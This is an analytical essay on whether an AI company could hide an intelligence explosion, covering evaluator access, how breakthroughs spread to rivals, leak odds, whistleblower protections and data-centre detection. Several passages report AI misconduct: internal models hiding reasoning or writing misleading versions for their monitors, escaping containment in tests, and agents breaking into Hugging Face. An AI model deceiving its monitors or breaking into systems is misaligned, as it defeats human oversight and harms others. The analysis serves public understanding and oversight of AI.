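METR's November assessment described several safeguards. METR took no payment, and it used the free model access mostly to analyse data. Anthropic had no control over its methods or conclusions. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR also told readers that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. These measures deal reasonably well with individual conflicts of interest, but Anthropic can still withdraw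 access, and the friendships remain even though METR disclosed them.

METR's findings give some reason to trust it. An evaluator beholden to Anthropic would probably not have publicised the difference between the two versions of the August report, or said that Anthropic might have crossed its own threshold months earlier. The headline result is weaker evidence of independence, because it suited Anthropic in some ways. Amodei had been saying since September that AI was accelerating dangerously, and the company's prospectus described a business built on recursive self-improvement. Gyges's objections about staffing and authority are harder to answer than the ones about friendship, because even an honest evaluator sees only what the company chooses to show.

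### Better access, still by invitation

The terms improved during 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. It also said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

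Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access to tools and systems as its own risk team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish. An evaluator who can search the company's systems is more likely to find something that nobody mentioned in an interview. But six people can't watch everything, and a small team at the top of the company could probably keep a project out of the systems the evaluators use.

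OpenAI has moved more slowly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but judges that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. Six days after signing the agreements, OpenAI published its pretraining losses, which showed a steeper bend than anything in Anthropic's index. No outside evaluator has yet published a comparable study of how much of that bend was due to AI.

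## How quickly do breakthroughs reach rivals?

Competitors have usually matched a new kind of AI model within four to nine months of its release. Before release, they have much less to work from, and what they do learn may not spread beyond the industry. Rapid copying therefore makes it hard for one company to stay far ahead, but it doesn't guarantee that the public will hear about an intelligence explosion.

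### How knowledge travels

A competitor can read a published paper on the day it appears, but needs longer to use it. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), even a company that understood a new method immediately might need about three months to train a model with it. Most companies would also need time to find out which details matter.

Researchers who change jobs take methods with them, sometimes from a leading company to a smaller one such as France's Mistral AI. But higher pay tends to draw researchers toward the leading American companies. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions also stay there. Job changes therefore probably spread knowledge faster among American companies than from America to China.

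Rumours can reach rivals before anyone changes jobs. Buck often hears about one AI company from friends at another, and researchers occasionally volunteer what seem to be important trade secrets. Suppliers may spread knowledge too. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), a newsletter article about a Chinese model, reports that American data companies are selling to Chinese developers. They may be selling the same practice tasks that American companies use for reinforcement learning. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly information spreads through any of these channels.

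Competitors can also study a product and work out how to build something similar. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information.

Learning that something is possible helps a competitor, because it no longer has to worry that the whole approach will fail. Suppose a research project costs $100 million and would be worth $300 million if it worked. A company that gives it a 20% chance expects to get back $60 million, so it doesn't start. If a rival then demonstrates a working version, the company might raise its estimate to 80%, which makes the expected return $240 million. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because other runners soon ran a mile in under four minutes once one had done it. The competitor still has to experiment, though, because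 a demonstration doesn't show how the system was built.

Companies sometimes make the same discovery independently because they use similar hardware, read the same papers and face the same problems. It can be hard to tell whether a company rediscovered an idea or got it through a leak.

### A scaling law that three companies knew

A scaling law predicts how well a model will perform from its number of parameters and the number of tokens it trains on. Training compute rises in proportion to both, so a company with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a bigger model and more data. In January 2020, OpenAI published a law implying that a company with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much data.

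DeepMind researchers corrected this in March 2022 in what became known as the Chinchilla paper. They found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the computing power calls for about 3.2 times as much of each (√10 ≈ 3.2). To test the rule, they trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model trained with about the same computing power but four times as many parameters and less than a quarter of the data.

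According to Buck, people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew the Chinchilla law when DeepMind published it. He doesn't say when or how they found out. Each company could have run its own experiments, or staff could have brought the knowledge with them when they changed companies, since former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. If OpenAI believed the different law it published in January 2020, the Chinchilla law was secret for less than 26 months, and perhaps much less.

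Buck's account is the only evidence for this episode, but it suggests that knowledge can spread among companies without reaching anyone else. More than one company had the finding, but outsiders didn't, and Buck thinks it would have helped them predict AI progress.

### Reasoning models, before and after o1

OpenAI kept a more valuable method, a way to train reasoning models, secret until it had a product to sell. The developer gives a model problems with checkable answers, lets it write out its reasoning, and rewards it when the final answer is right. Over many attempts, the model learns to write the kinds of reasoning that lead to correct answers.

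OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 but had its forerunner, Q*, by November 2023. Competitors had some hints in between. OpenAI had published research on rewarding individual steps of reasoning and had hired Noam Brown, known for his work on poker-playing AI. By mid-2024 every major lab was publishing work on letting models think for longer, as Cloutier, Kan and colleagues recount in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026). Still, none released a comparable model before OpenAI did. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies already knew its method.

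In January 2025, about four months after o1-preview went on sale, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and published the method behind it. R1 scored 12.1 points lower than o1 on Cloutier and colleagues' composite of tests, which has a maximum score of 100. DeepSeek closed that gap with an updated version on 28 May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview's release.

DeepSeek may also have used far less computing power than OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. But DeepSeek may have relied partly on American models. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) say in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns that DeepSeek had been extracting reasoning abilities from them since at least 2024, partly to train R1.

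OpenAI therefore kept the method to itself for about ten months, though it was still developing the method for part of that time. A competitor published a version four months after the first product appeared.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The best open-weight models are now Chinese, so measurements of the open-weight lag and the Chinese lag largely overlap. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on its capability index and counted back to the last date when no model was significantly better. This open-weight lag averaged four months, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

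The result depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of simulations that resample the test results. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, with an interval of 148.4 to 159.3. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, but Kimi K2.6 could still count as level with it under this rule. If Epoch AI had required a higher score, the average lag would have been six months. That seems more accurate, because open-weight models trailed by 8 points on average, which is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

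The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports its own tests in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports its own in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), a personal web page by yaroslavvb, makes a similar comparison using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The most recent figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

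| Tester | Comparison | Lag behind the best public models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023, general ability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, January to May 2026, general ability | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026, general ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026, general ability | About 6 months |
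| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2, June 2026, general ability | 3.4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The lag can vary with the task, even for a single model. On AISI's 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a Claude model released four months earlier. On simulated networks, where an attacker must complete a long series of steps, it only matched a Claude model released almost seven months earlier. Both gaps were shorter than most of the gaps AISI measured in 2025, which ranged from six to ten months.

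Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, divided opinion further. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that an American lead of six to twelve months might have collapsed. Cloutier and colleagues scored Kimi K3 above Anthropic's Fable 5, which was 37 days older, though they still preferred Fable for their own work. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models.

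Public benchmarks may overstate the abilities of open-weight models, because developers can train for them. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on one public programming benchmark, they scored 75.3 and 81.0. On a private benchmark that CAISI wrote, they scored 41.7 and 78.0. The gap may also be wider on the private benchmark because it is better at separating strong models.

All these figures compare released models. According to Interconnects, Z.ai (the company behind GLM) probably releases its models within days of finishing them. American companies take months, and their Chinese competitors can use that time to keep improving. If unreleased American models are two to five months ahead of public ones, and open-weight models are four to seven months behind the public ones, then open-weight models trail the unreleased models by roughly six to twelve months.

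### Copying abilities without methods

Distillation is the fastest way to copy a released model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

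Developers can block suspicious accounts, but Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that competitors can also buy other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to stop.

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a company reach similar abilities with several times less computing power. In one experiment, developers trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen on answers from DeepSeek's R1. It scored 72.6% on a mathematics contest and 62.1% on graduate-level science questions, compared with R1's 79.8% and 71.5%. Smaller versions did worse, and the 7-billion-parameter one scored 55.5% and 49.1%. Distilling R1 in this way takes only about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

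A distilled model can score well even if its developer doesn't know how to create those abilities from scratch. Buck therefore thinks the capability gap understates how far behind open-weight developers' algorithms are. Suppose a developer is five months behind in test scores but would be fifteen months behind without a stronger model to copy. If the leader stopped releasing models, the gap in scores would widen towards fifteen months, even if the leader's research didn't speed up.

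Nobody knows how large this hidden lag is. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' development strategies. Interconnects doesn't think distillation is the main factor, noting that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 by giving it much more reinforcement learning and other later training. A company can't distil the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning or the systems needed to run them at scale. Epoch AI agrees that a model typically needs its own trial and error to reason well across many kinds of problem.

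EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published disclosures don't quantify how much distillation matters to China's AI sector. It probably matters much more to some companies than to others, since Anthropic counted over 13 million exchanges with MiniMax but only about 150,000 with DeepSeek. Anthropic uses these campaigns to argue for limits on chip exports to China, so it has a reason to emphasise them.

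The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that distillation explains why Kimi K3 is weaker at hacking than at other tasks. American companies block many hacking requests, so a competitor copying their public models would collect fewer good examples.

### What happens if the leader stops releasing models

Cloutier and colleagues write that "nothing stays secret forever." In their account, one company makes a breakthrough, sells a product based on it and jumps ahead. Competitors then work out what it did and catch up, taking about half as long each time. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues use to mark the start of the era of AI agents.

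All of these cases measure how long rivals took to catch up after the leader released a product. If the leader kept its best model internal, competitors would lose most of their ways of catching up. The cases are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that no company could run an intelligence explosion alone for long.

| Channel | What competitors need | If the model stays internal |
|---|---|---|
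| Papers | A company willing to publish | The leader can withhold them |
| Studying the product | A released model or a public demonstration | Mostly stops |
| Distillation | Access to the model's answers | Stops, unless someone leaks access |
| Job changes and gossip | People who know the method and will share it | Continues, but weakens if fewer people know |
| Independent discovery | Their own researchers and computing power | Continues |
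| Theft | A way past the leader's security | Continues |

Independent discovery is the hardest route for the leader to block, but it would help rivals less during an intelligence explosion. If competitors took six months to rediscover a method while the leader worked at ten times the old pace, the leader would make progress that used to take five years. If the competitors then needed three months to train a model, the leader would gain the equivalent of another two and a half years. Competitors would also need enough chips. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and Epoch AI expects companies with more computing power to gain a further advantage by running more AI researchers.

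Competitors could keep up much better if they were also automating their own research. Anthropic and OpenAI both appear to be doing this, and each has models that could help it rediscover what the other has found. If a second company had an intelligence explosion that was only slightly slower, the leader would not get years ahead of it.

Rapid spread to rivals would limit the leader's advantage without necessarily revealing the explosion. Several companies could know about it while outsiders did not, as with the Chinchilla law. The public would then depend on competition for customers to push at least one of those companies to release its best model.

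### Theft could inform a foreign government first

Spies and hackers can learn about a breakthrough before its release. In 2023 a hacker with no known ties to a foreign government broke into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models, according to AI Frontiers. OpenAI didn't announce the break-in, and the public learned of it from the press more than a year later.

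Even without stealing a model, the hacker could have learned from researchers' messages how quickly the company was improving its models, how much of the work AI was doing, and which methods had succeeded. A foreign government with that information could recognise an intelligence explosion even if it couldn't reproduce one.

To catch up, a rival would probably want the model itself. AI Frontiers argues that a country trying to go from close follower to leader would have to steal internal models while they were new, because public models are already months old when they are released. Keeping a model internal therefore makes it more worth stealing. Google has said that its security for Gemini 2.5 was in line with the second of RAND's five security levels, and only the fifth is meant to withstand the world's most capable attackers.

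A government that stole such secrets would have good reasons to stay quiet. If it revealed what it knew, the developer might find the spy or fix the security weakness, and other countries might speed up their own programmes. Soviet intelligence kept quiet about the American atomic bomb project while most Americans knew nothing of it. Outsiders might notice a sudden rise in that government's AI spending, but they could easily attribute it to ordinary competition.

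The developer might not know about the theft either. It could keep withholding its progress from the public for fear of foreign spies while a foreign government was already reading its research updates.

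## Could staff keep the secret, and would a warning be believed?

A foreign spy has to find a way into a company, but employees are already inside, and any of them could call a reporter. How long they would all stay quiet depends partly on how many of them know. If each of N people leaks independently with probability p in any year, the probability of at least one leak within t years is

1 − (1 − p)^(Nt).

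Suppose each person who knows the secret independently has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year. If 1,000 people know, somebody will almost certainly leak it within a year. If only 30 know, the chance of a leak is 26% over a year and 14% over six months. The risk depends on the number of people multiplied by the length of time, so finishing in half the time protects the secret as much as telling half as many people. An intelligence explosion could reduce both numbers, because AI would take over work that people used to do and finish it sooner.

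### How often people leak

The 1% is only an example, and the answer depends heavily on it. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated p from three American scandals that insiders had exposed. He wanted to test whether popular conspiracy theories, such as the idea that NASA faked the Moon landings, could be true without anyone talking. For each scandal, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time the secret came out, and calculated the lowest p consistent with that.

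| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Lowest yearly leak rate per person | Chance of a leak in a year if 1,000 people know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million | 0.4% |
| Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million | 0.4% |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million | 22% |

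Even at the FBI's rate, a company where 1,000 people knew the secret would probably go a year without a leak. But Grimes deliberately chose figures that made leaks look rare, to make the conspiracy theories as plausible as possible. He counted the NSA's entire staff, though far fewer people probably knew about PRISM. If only 1,000 had known, the same calculation would give a leak rate 30 times as high. For Tuskegee, he used the modern staff size of the whole Public Health Service because he lacked historical figures for the small division responsible.

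Grimes's choice of cases, however, makes leaks look too common, because all three secrets came out and the sample leaves out secrets that people kept. He acknowledges this but thinks his cautious headcounts more than make up for it. That is a judgment he can't check, because nobody can count the secrets that never came out.

Grimes's formula also goes wrong for large groups, though the error hardly matters for a few dozen people. It treats the probability of at least one leak in a year as the expected number of leaks. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the chance of exposure within a year never rises above 63%, even if millions of people know. Grimes calculates that 411,000 NASA employees could have kept a faked Moon landing secret for 3.7 years before exposure became 95% likely. With the simpler formula above and the same leak rate, it would take 1.8 years. *Medical disinformation and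 the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021) uses the same leak rate formula.

AI companies probably leak more than Grimes's figures suggest. More than two dozen people, some from outside the companies, spoke to Mills for her November 2026 Axios report on unreleased models. If 12 were employees, and OpenAI and Anthropic had 10,000 staff between them, about 1,200 per million staff talked for that one story, which is five times Grimes's highest rate. Staff might be more careful with a secret their leaders were seriously trying to protect.

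### Why the formula can mislead

People don't decide independently whether to leak. A reporter with one source can ask others to confirm the story, and an employee who sees a colleague speak out may feel freer to do the same. Employees also share reasons to stay quiet, such as loyalty to the company or fear of helping China. If people tend to act alike, it is more likely that nobody leaks, even at the same average leak rate. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all staff accept the need for secrecy and nobody leaks, and a 50% chance that all have doubts and each has a 2% chance of leaking within a year. The average is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 people leaks within the year is about 50%, compared with almost 100% if they decided independently.

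The leak rate also depends on who knows. If a company picks its 30 most trusted people and each has a yearly leak rate of 0.1%, the chance of a leak in a year falls from 26% to 3%. The rate could rise as the work became more alarming. Someone who would keep quiet about a better coding model might speak out about a system the company could not control.

Money affects when employees resign to warn the public. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 to warn about AI, two months before he would have received his first shares, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Others who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably already received their shares. If an employee waits a few months for shares, an intelligence explosion may be over before they resign.

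Even loyal staff can leak a secret by accident. The public first learned of Claude Mythos from draft blog posts in a publicly accessible data store, according to Fortune's *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (2026).

### What an AI workforce would change

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that AI workers could make a large research project much easier to hide. A small team could direct thousands of AI systems, so fewer people would need to know. The company could also record everything those systems read and wrote, and they would not go home and talk to friends. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo's essay, predicts that only a few teams, the leadership and security staff would know what the newest systems could do. If that came to 100 people, each with a 1% chance of leaking per year, they would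 have a 60% chance of keeping the secret for six months, compared with less than 1% for a thousand people.

Early in an explosion, the company could not shrink the group so easily, because it would still need hundreds of human researchers, who would see the change in their own work. In 2026 Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* collected posts from Anthropic employees under the remark that they "are done coding". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff also made heavy use of the company's strongest models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2", to write code, run AI agents and generate data.

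Researchers whom the company moved off the project could still tell outsiders that AI had already sped up the work and that the company had then closed the project to most of its staff. But they wouldn't know how fast the work was going six months later. A small group could therefore hide how far an intelligence explosion had gone more easily than the fact that it had begun.

Moving people off the project could also provoke them to talk. Grimes warns that removing people from a secret quickly may cause panic and division among those involved, which would raise the leak rate. One reviewer of the forum post doubted that AI companies would reorganise this way, because they respect their employees' wishes and are slow to change course. The post's author thinks determined leaders could still do it, and could pass off the departures as an ordinary effort to run a leaner company. But while a company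 depends on human researchers, it can't risk angering many of them.

Friends at rival companies might also notice that a research team had stopped talking about its work, though people in the industry would learn more from such gossip than the public would.

AI systems working for a company might not keep its secrets reliably either. OpenAI's agents exposed an unreleased model when they broke into Hugging Face. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. A company can store everything such a system writes and still not know what it will do. Kokotajlo also asks whether developers should train AI systems to alert the public or the government if the company's leaders become corrupt, though a developer planning a secret project would presumably not do so.

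### A leak is not yet a warning that works

Grimes's formula assumes that the first serious leak ends the secret, but his cases suggest that objections can go unheeded for years. Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors at the FBI about its forensic tests between 1992 and 1997, and the scandal became public only in 1998. People questioned the ethics of the Tuskegee study in the mid-1960s, but it continued until Peter Buxtun exposed it in 1972. An intelligence explosion might be over much sooner, in a year or two or only a few months.

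Coxon got attention much faster. On 8 September 2026 he wrote on X that people building AI believed it could "kill us all by the end of the decade". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on keeping its models under control, and another colleague, Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with him.

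Sceptics see AI companies' talk about the dangers of their technology as a way to make their products seem all-powerful, so Coxon had to say that his warning was not a "marketing stunt". Giving up his Anthropic shares is good evidence that he was sincere, though he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. It doesn't show that he was right, and he didn't claim to be exposing a hidden breakthrough. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared that it would have to cut corners in future.

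Politicians disagreed about how seriously to take him. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. But one senior Democrat told Solender that people who made extreme predictions usually damaged their credibility. Six days after Coxon's posts, President Trump called the risks of AI a "hoax" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Kokotajlo had worried that a White House that knew about a secret project might discredit a whistleblower, but Trump's response shows that a president may dismiss a warning even when he has no secret to protect.

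The House of Representatives had only four more days in session before a six-week recess. A company working at ten times its old pace would make almost 14 months of ordinary progress in those six weeks.

Most Americans in a Politico poll accepted AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). At the end of September, 73% of Americans said they were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These people might well listen to a whistleblower, but a general fear of AI doesn't help them judge whether a particular company is hiding an intelligence explosion.

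### What evidence would convince outsiders

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* describes a scenario in which an AI researcher announces online that the explosion has begun. It predicts that the public would dismiss claims such as "our AI is capable of massively speeding up research", because people overstate AI's abilities all the time. People might be more likely to believe a claim that AI had caused harm in the real world.

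Alarm is common whether or not there is an explosion. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 5% chance that a company is hiding one. If employees would raise the alarm in 80% of real explosions, but also in 40% of cases without one, an alarm raises the outsider's estimate only to about 10%. Now suppose someone publishes detailed records of AI systems doing the company's research. If such records would come out in 30% of real explosions, and convincing fakes would appear in only 0.3% of other cases, the estimate rises from 5% to 84%.

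A commenter under the post made the same point without the numbers, saying that a whistleblower would need proof. Suggested proof included the results of a model's research, logs of it working by itself, and many internal messages or papers. The author became somewhat more optimistic about whistleblowers after this exchange, and advised employees to think in advance about what evidence they would need and whom they would contact.

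| Evidence | What it could show | Why outsiders might still doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| An employee's word | That the employee is worried | The employee may be mistaken, or may exaggerate |
| Internal messages or papers | What people at the company believed | The company could call them fake or misleading |
| Logs of a model doing research | What the model could do | Someone may have picked out its best work |
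| A proof or other result that anyone can check | That the ability exists | It says little about how fast abilities are growing |
| Dated test scores for a series of models | How fast progress is going | Outsiders can't repeat the tests |

Only the last kind of evidence directly measures an acceleration. A large volume of leaked records is also less convincing than it used to be, because AI can now write thousands of plausible messages or log entries, so outsiders would need someone to confirm that the records were real. The METR staff who now have employee-level access at Anthropic might be able to do so, if their agreement with the company allowed it.

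A result that others can check doesn't need such help to be believed. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that on the same day Coxon posted his warning, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had proved one of the Millennium Prize problems. A whistleblower will rarely have evidence this clear, and a company that wanted secrecy would not publish such a result.

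### The Axios report of November 2026

Mills's report of 24 November is the best test so far of how outsiders respond when many insiders speak without publishing data. Her sources said that unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones, that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers, and that the models had become difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. People in and around the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Several employees thought that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

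The report contained no test scores, no dates for the breakthroughs and no estimate of how fast the models were improving. Mills did say that the models did not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field. Readers could point to the Riemann proof and the Hugging Face break-in as signs that the models were powerful, but both were already public. To believe the rest, readers had to trust Mills and people she did not name.

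Kaplan's figures, published ten days later, allow a rough check for Anthropic. They imply a lead of about three and a half months, which is substantial, but a reader of "far more powerful" could easily have imagined a larger one. Mills's sources may have exaggerated, or a few months of progress may have brought abilities that frightened them without raising the company's index much. OpenAI has published nothing that would allow the same check on its models.

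In the replies that Mills quoted, neither company denied the central claim. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that its responsibility "covers how we use models ourselves, not only what we release", and that it might slow down even at a cost to itself. It had already delayed the pretraining of one recent model to improve security. The next day, Amodei personally disputed a separate Axios story about whether humans should give up some control to AI. His willingness to challenge Axios's reporting is weak evidence that he didn't think the first story was badly wrong.

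Senators responded within a day or so. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports that Mark Kelly called for safeguards and "independent examiners in these companies, now", while Bernie Sanders wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development. Brian Schatz and Chris Van Hollen also demanded action. Three of the four are Democrats, and Sanders is an independent who votes with them. They were reacting to the danger of losing control of AI, and in the statements Mills quoted, none of them asked how fast the companies were progressing. Kelly's examiners could find that out, but only if their job included measuring it.

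Even Marcus (2026), a prominent sceptic, took the story seriously. In *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, he wrote that some of it might be public relations, but that "some of it seems to reflect genuine fear". He had dismissed Anthropic's handling of Mythos as a publicity routine. He was more persuaded when two dozen people told a reporter similar things than he had been by Anthropic's own warnings, though their accounts could not establish how far ahead the internal models were.

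### Contracts and legal protection

Employees who want to speak may have a lot to lose. In 2024 Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares he had already earned by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The law gave him little protection. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

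That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because they protect people who report illegal conduct, and the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

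The same gap applies to an intelligence explosion. Companies can legally use AI to speed up research, and they generally don't have to tell the public about it. An employee who reported a secret explosion might therefore not be reporting anything illegal, unless the company had broken a specific duty to disclose it.

Congress had not closed this gap by late 2026. In August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging it to strengthen the proposals before it. On 9 October, three House members from both parties introduced a bill to protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). The bill, which has not become law, might help an employee whose company had misled its customers about its models, but it is less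 clear that silence alone would count as wrongdoing.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, goes further in one respect. It bars frontier AI developers from punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no law. But it covers only employees whose job is to deal with serious safety risks, so an ordinary engineer who noticed that research had sped up tenfold would not be protected. It also protects reports to managers, the state's attorney general and federal authorities, but not to the press. Anthropic's stock market listing gives its staff another route, because federal law protects employees of listed companies who report that the company has deceived its shareholders.

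Legal protection doesn't always save a whistleblower's job. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. They point out that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and other employees draw their own conclusions.

Kokotajlo would rather make whistleblowing less necessary. He wants companies to publish their argument for why their systems are safe and encourage employees to criticise it publicly without prior approval. Employees could then raise doubts before they had to choose between keeping their job and leaking. But they could discuss only what they knew, and in a secret project most would know very little.

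The few people who knew would have little hope of leaking anonymously. Mills's sources could hide among thousands of colleagues, but if only 30 people knew about an intelligence explosion, the company would have a short list of suspects.

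## Could the computing power be hidden?

A secret intelligence explosion might need only a few dozen people but would need a great many chips. Outsiders would probably notice a new data centre large enough for frontier research. They would find it much harder to tell what an existing data centre was computing. The leading companies already have so many chips that they would have little reason to build another data centre in secret.

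### What a large data centre shows to the outside

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw about 70 megawatts alone and about 150 with the rest of the servers and the network. Rougher estimates come to 100 or 120. The biggest sites are far larger. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the largest, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, at about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment alone, compared with the city of San Diego's average use of about 800.

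Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which the operator has to remove from the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The heat itself may become easier to see. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can photograph it at 3.5-metre resolution, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

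Large sites also leave a paper trail. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so American operators normally need air-quality permits, and the applications often include blueprints and the owner's name. Epoch AI estimates that a site costs about $38 billion per gigawatt, or $3.8 billion for 100 megawatts. About two-thirds of that is for computing hardware. Chip suppliers, lenders, builders and the local electricity company all learn something about a project of that size.

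Neighbours may also look closely. In Memphis, Musk's xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site. Photographs taken from a hired aircraft in spring 2025 showed 35, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and xAI began removing the extra turbines after people complained.

Outsiders would have time to notice a large new data center being built. The largest sites take just under two years to go from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and free satellite images show the land being cleared. A company that needed such a site for an intelligence explosion would therefore reveal its plans to expand a year or more ahead, but not what it planned to use the site for.

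### From cooling fans to chip counts

Epoch AI usually starts with a rumour, a news story or a company announcement. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched satellite images for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana. They then count the cooling units and calculate

power for computing = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

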